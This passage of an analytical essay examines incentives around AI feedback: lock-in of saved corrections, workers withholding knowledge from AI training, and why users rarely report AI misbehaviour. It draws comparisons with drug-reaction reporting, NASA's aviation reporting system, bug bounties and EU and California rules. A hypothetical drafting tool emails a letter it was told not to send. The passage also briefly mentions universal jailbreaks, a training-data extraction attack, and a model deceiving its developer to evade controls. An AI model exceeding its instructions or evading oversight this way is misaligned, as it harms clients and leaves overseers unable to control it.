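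These tools aren't evidence that any vendor has charged a customer more because of saved corrections. A vendor couldn't easily do that to a single individual who pays a public list price. Large organisations are more exposed because they negotiate their own contracts. They also have more to move than one person's memory, including permissions and connections to their own databases.

Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organisations, since it can train on the reactions of a particular group of users. Import tools would help much less with this private training, because the programmers would never write their lessons down and there would be no text to copy. Their employer could get a model that suits it unusually well but have no way to take it to another vendor.

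### When the model changes

A customer can also lose part of a lesson's value without changing vendors. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days after many people complained. Users still had their saved memories and instructions, but the new model behaved differently with them. Anyone who had spent months adjusting their requests to GPT-4o had to start again.

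Customers with private fine-tuned models can lose more. When OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, customers can keep their training examples, but to get the same kind of private model they will have to find another vendor or a model they can run themselves, and pay again for training and testing. If the examples account for $15,000 of a $20,000 investment, a customer that starts again elsewhere loses the other $5,000.

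However, new models often make old corrections unnecessary. A model trained on text from 2025 is more likely to know that a tenant can now object by email, so the firm may lose nothing by discarding that instruction. Keeping it could even do harm, for example by making the model spend time on a check it no longer needs. Small updates can also make corrections unnecessary. Cursor updates Composer so often that a team may soon be telling the model to avoid a bad habit it no longer has.

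This reduces the loss from a withdrawal. It also weakens the vendor's position at renewal, because a customer won't pay to keep lessons that a rival's model doesn't need. But it gives customers less reason to make corrections. Suppose a lesson costs $5 to save and would spare the firm $4 of work a year for two years. If the firm expects a new model to get the rule right after one year, the lesson is worth only $4, and the firm would do better to fix its letters by hand until then.

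The argument applies mainly to general lessons. A vendor can find the current German Civil Code without the firm's help, but a model can't learn from public text how this firm addresses landlords. Legislatures also keep amending statutes, so new mistakes replace some of the old ones. A firm with a library of examples can give the new model the old tasks without the instructions, then delete the instructions for any task the model gets right.

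### Who gains when employees teach the system

Even when a correction stays inside the firm, the employee who made it may not benefit, and the firm keeps the correction if she leaves.

The best evidence on how this affects employees comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a company that sells business software. Another company supplied an AI assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it on customer chats. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by top performers so that the assistant would learn skills that are hard to write down, such as calming an angry customer. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

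The software company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, partly because only two people ran the training sessions. Agents on the same team therefore got it at different times. The researchers compared the change in agents' results after they got access with the change over the same months among agents without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between agents and for changes that affect everyone, such as tax season. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the results, but the estimates were similar in a small pilot that assigned agents at random.

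| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All agents | +15% |
| Lowest fifth by earlier performance | +36% |
| Highest fifth by earlier performance | No significant change |

New agents gained the most. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Weaker agents' messages also became more like those of the strongest agents. When the assistant crashed, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned something they could keep. Crashes were rare, so this last estimate is imprecise.

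So the assistant probably passed the best agents' methods on to their weaker colleagues. The best agents gained little. They solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied, perhaps because the agents accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they couldn't tell whether top performers earned anything extra for supplying the patterns. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. The bonuses depended on customer-service targets such as chats per hour, which don't reward an agent for producing examples that help colleagues. The assistant could therefore raise a weaker agent's pay, but probably not that of a top agent who worked no faster with it.

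Even the weaker agents' gain may not last, because managers said companies commonly adjust targets when too many people reach them. Suppose an agent gets a bonus for solving 2.2 problems an hour. The assistant raises her rate from 2.0 to 2.3, and she earns the bonus until the company raises the target to 2.5. She is then solving more problems for her old pay. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

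Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may need to reward people for contributing to AI training. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask skilled agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. If this work becomes a recognised job with better pay, top agents have a good reason to correct the system carefully.

The study covers one company and an early AI system that advised people without replacing them. Other companies also train assistants on their employees' work. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, trained the assistant described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026) on service chats, order details and customer information. As such systems become able to handle more chats alone, a customer service agent who teaches them takes a bigger risk.

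### Translators and their edits

Freelance translators can see the effect on their pay more directly, because clients often pay them by the word. Translation agencies commonly keep a translation memory, a database that pairs each original sentence with its translation, and pay less when a new text repeats a stored sentence. Many also pay a reduced rate for editing a machine translation. Agencies can save the edited sentences in the translation memory and use them to train the next translation system.

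Suppose a translator gets 10 cents a word for new text and 3 cents a word for repeated text. A 10,000-word manual earns her $1,000. If 8,000 of those words return unchanged in next year's edition, which is the same length, she earns $440 for it. She also has less work to do, so a lower fee isn't unfair in itself.

The disputes are mostly about how much to reduce the fee and who owns the edits. A translator who gets a poor machine draft may spend almost as long on it as on a new translation, for a much lower fee. Hourly pay would solve this, since a worse draft would cost the agency more, but it wouldn't compensate the translator when her edits make later jobs cheaper.

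### Employers that record their staff

Some employers collect this knowledge without asking for corrections. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes (Reuters, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the software would take some screenshots. Meta wanted examples of how people use computers so it could train AI agents to do the same tasks. It promised not to use the data in performance reviews, but it was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce.

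Most of what this software captures is ordinary work, not correction. That could change, because Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, expects agents to "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it, according to a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Engineers at Google already work roughly this way. Singh and colleagues note that AI generates about three quarters of the company's new code and engineers approve it.

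Recording lets employees contribute with almost no effort, but it also makes it harder for them to refuse. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against Meta's programme, according to Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Only some employees would be able to opt out completely, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*.

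On 22 June 2026 Meta paused the whole programme while it investigated how sensitive employee data had become readable by anyone in the company. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) attributes the pause to that exposure, so the pause doesn't show that Meta had accepted the employees' objections.

Recordings, like silent edits, leave out people's reasons. An employer that wants the reason has to ask for it, and the employee can decide how much to explain.

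In China, a project called colleague.skill prompted public jokes about this kind of request. The joke is that an employer needn't worry about its best employee leaving if it can first "distill" that person into a file of instructions. The World of Chinese reports that more than 6,600 people bookmarked the project on GitHub within five days.

kokimemo, the author of *Anti-distill Skill*, takes the threat seriously and has built a tool to help employees protect their most valuable knowledge when an employer demands such a file. kokimemo claims that all major technology companies now make this demand. That is weak evidence, since it comes from somebody promoting a remedy, but the tool does show that some people want to withhold what they know.

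### When it makes sense to withhold

An employee has good reason to teach an AI system if it takes over work she dislikes and her employer lets her keep some of the time saved. If the lawyer's tool learns to format letters correctly, she can spend more of her day on legal arguments. She may also win a promotion as the person who knows how to make the tool work. These benefits disappear if the firm responds by giving her more letters to write, or if she has taught the tool the part of the job that made her hard to replace.

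*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models this choice over two periods, and the firm and the worker bargain over pay in each. Knowledge the worker reveals in the first period can train an AI system, which lets the firm produce something in the second period even if the job stays empty. The firm can't write a contract that demands particular knowledge, because it doesn't know what the worker knows. It also can't commit in advance to the second period's pay.

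Suppose a worker produces 100 a year when she uses all her knowledge, and she and the firm split the gain from employing her equally. Without AI, she earns 50 a year. If she reveals everything in the first year, the firm can train an AI system that produces 40 without her. Employing her in the second year then adds only 60, so her pay falls to 30.

If the worker holds back in the first year, she produces 80 and the AI system can produce only 10. The firm expects this and pays her 40 in the first year. In the second year, employing her adds 90, so she earns 45.

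| | Worker's pay, year 1 | Worker's pay, year 2 | Worker's total | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Worker reveals everything | 50 | 30 | 80 | 120 |
| Worker holds back | 40 | 45 | 85 | 95 |

The worker is better off holding back than revealing everything, but both she and the firm would be better off if the AI didn't exist. Cullen and colleagues show that this can happen when the harm from withholding outweighs the benefit of the AI. The firm would gain by promising to keep her pay at 50, because then she would have no reason to hold back. But she can't rely on that promise, just as Becker's trainee can't rely on the promise of a course.

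Withholding what she knows protects a worker only if her employer can't learn it from someone else. If a colleague has already taught the AI everything it needs to produce 40, the worker will earn 30 in the second year whatever she does, so she may as well share. Ten lawyers who know about the change to section 574b can't protect their jobs by keeping it secret unless all ten do. A lawyer who is the only one to understand how a difficult client thinks has much more to gain by keeping that to herself.

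We should therefore expect employees to correct routine mistakes fairly freely but to be more careful about sharing rare knowledge. This would be a problem for employers, because many people can make routine corrections but only one may have the rare knowledge.

### How much withholding is there?

There is little direct evidence of employees withholding corrections from AI systems at work. The best evidence comes from experiments on what people say they would do, or on what they do with data from a side job.

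Cullen and colleagues recruited 1,039 American employees through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Everybody watched a short video about what AI can do at work, and one version also explained that employers can train AI on records of employees' work. People who saw that version scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share, which covered things like documenting their work or demonstrating their skills on video. They were also more likely to say they would work more slowly or avoid monitored systems, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

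In a later version of the experiment, researchers offered 971 people a real $10 bonus for letting AI developers use their past survey answers, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Of those who had seen the explanation about training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. This is stronger evidence, because people who refused gave up $10. But most of the informed group still accepted, and survey answers are worth less to most people than the expertise behind their careers.

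Surveys suggest that withholding knowledge could be common among workers, but they rely on self-reports. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports that 30% of those who admitted sabotage, or less than a tenth of all workers surveyed, gave fear of losing their job as the main reason. Sabotage can also mean many things besides withholding knowledge.

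Many of the 4,000 office workers surveyed by Adaptavist, a consultancy, were reluctant to share what they know, according to Information Age's *Knowledge gatekeeping now rife in the workplace*. *From Synergy to Strain* (2026) links working with AI to job insecurity and hiding knowledge. Neither result shows how often employees notice an AI system's mistake and choose not to correct it.

Wage figures that Fortune reports for 321 occupations are consistent with the bargaining model, in which workers keep their jobs but earn less. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to less exposed ones, with no statistically significant effect on employment. However, the figures don't show whether employers had trained AI on those workers' knowledge, and wage growth may have slowed for other reasons.

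Employees can also teach a system less without meaning to. In the customer support study, top agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though this slightly reduced the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant got worse during the study, but they warn that later versions may have fewer original replies to learn from. A chat log doesn't show whether a top agent accepted an adequate suggestion to save effort or to keep a better answer to herself.

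## Why users and customers report or do not report misbehaviour

An employee may keep a correction to herself to protect her job. Most people who see an AI system misbehave have a simpler reason not to report it: they have already dealt with the problem. Misbehaviour here means breaking instructions, deceiving, exceeding authority or causing harm, not ordinary poor work.

Suppose the lawyer's drafting tool emails an unfinished letter to the landlord, although the firm has told it to ask before sending anything. She fixes the problem by phoning to withdraw the letter and blocking the tool's access to email. To report the problem, she would have to tell somebody who can act beyond her own case, such as the firm's IT department, the vendor or a regulator.

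### Fixing and reporting

Once the lawyer has blocked the tool's email access, it can't do the same thing to her again. She has the whole private benefit, called s in the earlier model, before she even thinks about reporting. Three costs now matter:

- c is the cost of writing the report.
- d is the expected cost of what the report discloses.
- b is the expected cost to the vendor of knowing about the fault, for example because it then has to tell a regulator.

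The net returns from a report, as opposed to a fix, are:

| Who | Net return from a report |
|---|---|
| The user | φ(1 − α)g + r − c − d |
| The vendor | φαNg − r − b |
| Society | φNg − c − d |

The social return leaves out b because much of it may be money that the vendor owes to people it has harmed.

In this invented example, the tool will send an unapproved email for one user in 10,000 over the next year, and each email will cost its user $500. With a million users, that makes 100 emails and $50,000 of harm. A report has a one in fifty chance of getting the fault fixed, so it is worth $1,000 to all users combined. Writing it would take the lawyer an hour, worth $200. Even if she hadn't blocked the tool from sending email, her own expected gain from reporting would be only a tenth of a cent. All 100 affected users could solve the problem for themselves without telling the vendor.

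If the vendor captures half of the $1,000, it could pay her the $200 and still gain. But if knowing about the fault would cost it $400, it would offer at most $100, and she wouldn't write the report. The vendor's share is also likely to be smaller for misbehaviour than for ordinary mistakes, because some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, such as a tenant whose private details reach the landlord. The vendor earns nothing by sparing them unless they could sue it or damage its reputation.

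Users have more reason to report a fault when they can't fix it themselves. A lawyer who is locked out of her case files will contact the vendor within minutes, because reporting is the only way to get them back. Vendors are therefore likely to hear quickly about outages and lost files, and much less about misbehaviour that users can contain.

People who see the same fault may also wait for each other to report it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose each lawyer at the firm would gain $20 if somebody told the IT department about the emails, and reporting them costs the person who does it $5. In the symmetric equilibrium, each lawyer is indifferent between reporting and waiting, so the chance that nobody else reports is 5/20, or one quarter.

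With two witnesses, each has a 75% chance of reporting, and there is a 6% chance that neither does. With ten witnesses, each has only a 14% chance of reporting, and the chance that nobody does rises to 21%. So a fault that many people have noticed can be more likely to go unreported than one noticed by only two.

### Leaving instead of complaining

A dissatisfied customer can also go elsewhere. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, when customers leave, and voice, when they complain to get things changed. He began with the Nigerian railways, which performed badly for years despite competition from trucks. He argued that the competition had made the railways less likely to improve, contrary to what economists would expect, because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks and the government covered the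 losses.

Suppose a tool is worth $10,000 a year to a firm if it behaves and $6,000 if it keeps misbehaving. A rival's tool is worth $9,500. Complaining costs $1,000 in staff time. The firm's best choice depends on the cost of switching and on how likely a complaint is to fix the problem.

| | A complaint works 40% of the time | A complaint works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs $1,000 | Leaves (worth $8,500) | Leaves (worth $8,500) |
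| Switching costs $5,000 | Complains (worth $6,600) | Stays and says nothing (worth $6,000) |

Memory import tools protect customers from hold-up by making it easier to switch, but they can also lead a firm to leave when it would otherwise have complained. The old vendor sees a cancelled subscription and may never learn about the fault, which then remains for its other customers.

Hirschman also saw that vendors take a complaint more seriously if the customer could easily leave. This helps large customers most, since a vendor will listen to a bank that pays $500,000 a year sooner than to an individual who pays $240. In the example, though, a firm that can switch for $1,000 would complain only if it thought the complaint had more than an 87.5% chance of working. Loyalty can keep customers long enough for them to try complaining before they leave, but vendors can't rely on much loyalty when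 the best model changes every few months.

Some people can't leave. The lawyer's employer chose her tool, and a job applicant rejected by an AI system was never its customer. They can only complain, and they usually have the least influence over the vendor.

### What a report discloses

Clicking a rating button can change what a vendor may do with a conversation, even though it looks like the easiest way to report a problem. Anthropic keeps rated conversations from both consumer and business accounts for up to five years, along with the user's custom styles and preferences. For a consumer who has refused training, a click can therefore extend storage from 30 days to five years. Opting out doesn't prevent this, as Wheeler (2025) pointed out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* when the terms changed.

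A bug report or a rating from a business customer can allow Anthropic to train on chats and coding sessions. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's and customer's IDs before using it and doesn't combine it with their other conversations. It also leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive.

These limits reduce the risk but don't remove it. A conversation that has been separated from an account still includes the tenant's name in the letter and any text the lawyer copied into the chat from a connected file.

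A rating can override an opt-out at OpenAI too. Google keeps Gemini chats for up to 72 hours even when a user has turned off Keep activity, partly to process feedback. So at all three companies, a user's general privacy setting doesn't fully control what happens to feedback.

Anthropic's terms discourage reports most among customers with confidential work. If a law firm on a business plan rates a chat, it gives up the protection it chose the plan for. A consumer who already lets Anthropic train on her chats gives up almost nothing more by rating one, because Anthropic would keep it for five years anyway.

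There is a reasonable case for sending the whole conversation, because an engineer can't tell whether the tool disobeyed an instruction without seeing the instruction, which may be forty messages earlier. A form that let the lawyer choose which messages to send would protect her client better, but it would take longer to fill in, and she might leave out a message the engineer needs.

### Effort and doubt

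Users can report misbehaviour only if they can find somewhere to report it. When Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features in 2025, eight had no feedback mechanism. The rest all offered categories for poor quality, such as inaccuracy, but only some offered categories for harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put "report" in a different menu from "feedback", and reporting a legal problem usually took more steps than reporting a bad answer. A few products let people send feedback from the website but not from the phone app.

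Most of the products didn't explain who would read the feedback or what would happen next. When a form had a privacy notice, users often saw it only after clicking the thumb icon, and sometimes only after their vote had been sent. The eBay customers in the study suspected that nobody would read their feedback. They also doubted that they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law, so a form that asks them to choose a legal category is a poor way to learn about misbehaviour.

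Participants weren't very worried about privacy. Most didn't mind sending their user ID, and some wanted to include it so that eBay could contact them. But each received $50 for taking part, and they were shoppers imagining a fault in a shopping assistant, so they had less to lose than a lawyer working on a client's file.

She may also have to incriminate herself, because explaining how the tool sent the letter means saying that she connected it to her email, perhaps without asking the firm. An employee who saw the misbehaviour while using a personal account for company work would have to admit breaching company policy. The people who know most about how a system misbehaved will often be the ones who gave it too much access.

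Public complaints are different because a funny or alarming screenshot can earn its author attention. That attention serves as r, and the vendor doesn't have to pay for it. It encourages people to report dramatic failures that fit in a screenshot, but a post about a drafting tool sending an email one step too early is unlikely to attract much attention.

### The customer's reasons for silence

A firm that learns about the unapproved email could tell the vendor, but the same facts might show that the firm failed to supervise its software, and a written report could later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. The firm also owes its client confidentiality. If the incident becomes public, other clients may wonder what else the tool has sent.

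If there is a 1% chance that a report leads to a claim or a lost client costing $50,000, the expected cost of reporting rises by $500, more than twice the value of the lawyer's hour. The firm can reduce this risk by describing the fault without the client's details, which takes more time, or by phoning its account manager, which leaves less in writing.

Some firms will stop individual reports altogether. According to Anthropic, the owner of an organisation's Claude account can switch off the rating buttons for everybody in it. This is a sensible way for a law firm to prevent a stray click from sending a client conversation to the vendor. But it also removes the easiest way for employees to report misbehaviour to the vendor, so their reports won't get there unless the firm collects them itself and passes on the important ones.

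Customers do have some reasons to report. If the tool has deleted files or sent confidential documents to the wrong person, the customer may need the vendor's logs to find out how far the damage went. It may also want a refund, or need to show its insurer that it acted promptly. The benefits of reporting grow with the harm, so we should expect customers to report serious incidents more often than near misses, even though a near miss can reveal the same fault while doing much less harm.

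### What the vendor gains and risks

Vendors benefit from hearing about misbehaviour early. In the example, a report after the first unapproved email could prevent the other 99. Changing one permission setting is easier than apologising to 100 law firms, and the vendor would rather learn of the fault from a customer than from the press.

In many legal systems, an injured person has a stronger case against a manufacturer that knew about a danger and failed to warn its customers. Some reporting duties also begin only when a company becomes aware of an incident. A vendor therefore has a reason to prefer simple feedback such as votes, which helps it improve the product, over detailed accounts of harm.

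No public evidence shows that any AI vendor avoids reports for this reason. The poor forms that Frik and colleagues found could just as well come from designers who copied a general satisfaction survey. The incentive still matters to outsiders, because they can't easily tell a vendor that has few incidents from one that makes them hard to report.

### What doctors do about side effects

Medical researchers have studied the difference between fixing a problem and reporting it for decades. A doctor whose patient reacts badly to a drug stops the drug and treats the patient. Reporting the reaction to the authorities mostly helps other doctors' patients.

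Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had counted side effects by an intensive method, which allowed an estimate of the share that never reached the official reporting system. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half lay between 82% and 98%.

| Setting | Median share not reported |
|---|---|
| All 37 studies | 94% |
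| General practice, all reactions (5 studies) | 95% |
| General practice, more serious reactions (same 5 studies) | 80% |
| Hospitals, more serious reactions (5 studies) | 95% |
| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs (19 studies) | 85% |

Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. In general practice, doctors reported about one in five of the more serious reactions, compared with one in twenty overall, but the hospital studies showed no such improvement. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. Low reporting isn't inevitable, though. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

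Effort doesn't fully explain under-reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2009 review found under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A doctor who doesn't know that the authorities want reports of suspected reactions won't send one, even if the form is short.

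Even trained doctors with a patient in front of them leave most reports unwritten once they have solved the immediate problem. The 94% figure doesn't predict the rate for AI users, though. Doctors have professional obligations and an official body to write to, which most AI users lack, but a doctor's report also takes far longer than a click.

Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. To get one, researchers would have to count misbehaviour independently of user reports, then check how much of it users had reported. The dataset in which fewer than 4% of ChatGPT conversations contained feedback doesn't provide this figure, because most of the other conversations may have contained nothing to report.

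### How aviation gets pilots to report

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for getting such details to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

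The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 as a result. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, helps to fund it, but NASA runs it, so pilots don't send their confessions to the body that can punish them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other member of the aviation community describes an incident or a hazard.
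2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If the hazard looks urgent, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that is able to fix it.
3. Analysts group reports about the same event, select some for closer study, and may phone the reporter to clarify the details.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can use it as proof of having reported.
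5. The coded report enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Reporting can also protect pilots from penalties. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it. The violation must also have been accidental and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

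Waiving the suspension for pilots who report their mistakes gives them a financial reason to report, even though no one pays them to. Suppose a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a 5% chance of a suspension that would cost $20,000 in pay. Filing a report is then worth $1,000 to the pilot on average, which easily justifies an hour of writing. The waiver is worth most to people who have made a mistake, and they are the ones who know how it happened.

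NASA's aviation reporting system received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to small, practical changes. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted cross on an area of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots wouldn't mistake the area for an active taxiway. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

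These numbers show that people will send many reports to a body they trust, but not what share of incidents gets reported, because nobody counts the incidents that pilots keep to themselves. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

Independence and confidentiality could help with AI as well, since a customer might tell a neutral body something it wouldn't tell its vendor. The waiver is harder to copy, because a user who sees an AI system misbehave usually hasn't broken a rule, so there is no penalty to waive. The lawyer who connected the tool to her email without permission could be penalised by her firm or her professional body, but an AI vendor can't promise her protection from either.

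Removing identities is also harder for AI conversations than for aviation reports. A report about a confusing taxiway still makes sense without the pilot's name, but the facts of a tenancy dispute may identify the tenant even without a name. NASA's analysts can phone the pilot before they remove the name. A vendor that separates feedback from user accounts before studying it probably can't ask the user what she had told the tool to do.

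### Researchers and rewards for finding flaws

Unlike ordinary users, researchers who look for faults in AI systems benefit personally from what they find, because they can publish it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever sometimes made it print passages from its training data, including personal contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing in November, to give the company time to respond. This practice, known as coordinated disclosure, is standard in computer security.

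*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI has far less infrastructure for reporting flaws than ordinary software does. Someone outside the company who finds a flaw may not know where to report it. If they broke the vendor's terms of use to find it, they could lose their account or face legal action. And because companies build models in similar ways, a trick that works on one model often works on others, so telling only one vendor leaves the rest exposed.

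The paper therefore proposes a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for people who investigate in good faith, and a way to pass each report to every company it concerns. The last proposal addresses the kind of failure seen in the Dulles crash. The form would suit researchers better than the lawyer, though, because it asks for technical details about the system and how to reproduce the flaw.

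Some vendors pay for reports of flaws, but mostly for particular kinds. In May 2025 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards across many requests. That July OpenAI offered the same amount for a universal jailbreak that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Google launched a reward scheme for its AI products in October 2025 that paid up to $20,000, before bonuses, for security flaws such as an attack that makes an assistant take a harmful action. Google excluded jailbreaks and bad content from the scheme and directed people to report them through the ordinary feedback button.

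If the lawyer thought her report had a 1% chance of earning $20,000, the expected reward would cover the $200 her hour is worth. But reward schemes are designed for people who can break a system on purpose, and much of the misbehaviour users see happens without an attack. The lawyer's tool did something it had been told not to do, and she may be unable to make it happen again.

Unlike goodwill, rewards can counter the volunteer's dilemma, in which each person waits for others to act, because schemes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. But the vendor may also require that person to keep the flaw secret. OpenAI made participants in its biology scheme sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is understandable when the finding could help somebody build a weapon, but it means that other vendors don't learn about the flaw from the person who found it.

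### Who has a legal duty to report

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed reporting rules, but they mainly cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, grade students or decide who gets essential services. The Act calls the vendor a provider and the customer a deployer. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

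The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a customer organisation that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the organisation has reason to think that the AI system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must notify the vendor or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system.

Article 72 requires vendors of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after sale. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires those vendors to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, they must not investigate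 in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. A company that updates its model several times a day could easily do this by accident.

Articles 72 and 73 partly address the worry about vendors' wilful ignorance. Under Article 73 alone, a vendor could keep the reporting period from starting by not reading the messages it receives. But Article 72 requires vendors to look for problems, and in some cases the reporting period can start when the customer becomes aware of one.

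The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Article 26 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Articles 72 and 73, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. On paper, vendors must therefore already report incidents involving high-risk systems, although the rules defining those systems won't apply for another year. It is unclear how much this duty requires in the meantime. The Commission's final guidance on Article 73 had still not appeared in July, nearly a year after its deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

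Under separate rules, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, even if nobody uses the model in a high-risk system. The Commission published a reporting template for them in November 2025.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models, those using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed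 to provoke it.

| Rule | Who must act | Applies from | What an ordinary user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Tell the organisation |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Vendors of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, with the definition of high-risk postponed | Send feedback that the vendor should analyse |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Vendors of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, with the definition of high-risk postponed | Make the vendor aware of an incident |
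| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2026 | Report directly to the state |

None of these rules requires an ordinary user to report anything. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as the European Union's *Article 73* notes. A user can still trigger a vendor's duty to report by telling it about a serious incident, because the vendor then can't claim to be unaware of it. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can also complain to the authorities under Article 85. The AI Office can use its powers in response, but a complaint doesn't oblige it to open an investigation.

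SB 53 goes further by requiring the state to set up a reporting channel for the public. But the office that runs it must review reports from developers, while it can choose whether to review those from everyone else. The law protects certain employees of AI developers from retaliation if they disclose dangers, but it doesn't protect a customer's employee who reports a vendor's product against her employer's wishes.

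The unapproved email meets none of these thresholds, so neither the firm nor the vendor would have to report it under these rules, however often the tool sent one. A drafting tool for a private law firm isn't normally a high-risk system, since the relevant category covers AI that courts use, and a premature letter is not a catastrophe. Privacy law might apply if the letter contained the tenant's personal data, but the firm would then report a data breach to a privacy regulator, which would mainly look at the tenant's data, not at whether the same tool was ignoring its instructions at other firms.

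## How incentives shape the quality of deployment records

Nobody has to report the unapproved email, so the vendor will learn about it only if somebody makes the effort. Most edits, ratings and explanations are also voluntary. Together with logs and approvals, they make up a deployment record, which engineers, customers and regulators may use as evidence of how a system behaves. Users mostly correct faults that they can see and that cause them problems, so the record contains many of these faults and few that go unnoticed or harm somebody else.

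### Why reports misstate what goes wrong

Suppose people use a drafting tool for 10,000 sessions a month. An obvious fault, such as a letter that breaks off halfway, occurs in 2% of sessions, and users report it 5% of the time. A subtle but harmful fault, such as a letter that relies on a repealed rule, occurs in 1%, and users report it only 0.2% of the time, because few notice it and those who do just fix the letter.

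| | Obvious fault | Subtle fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the fault | 200 | 100 | 2 to 1 |
| Chance that a user reports it | 5% | 0.2% | 25 to 1 |
| Expected reports | 10 | 0.2 | 50 to 1 |

The obvious fault is twice as common as the subtle one but produces fifty times as many reports. A vendor that ranks problems by the number of reports may never get to the subtle fault, which has an 82% chance of going unreported in any given month.

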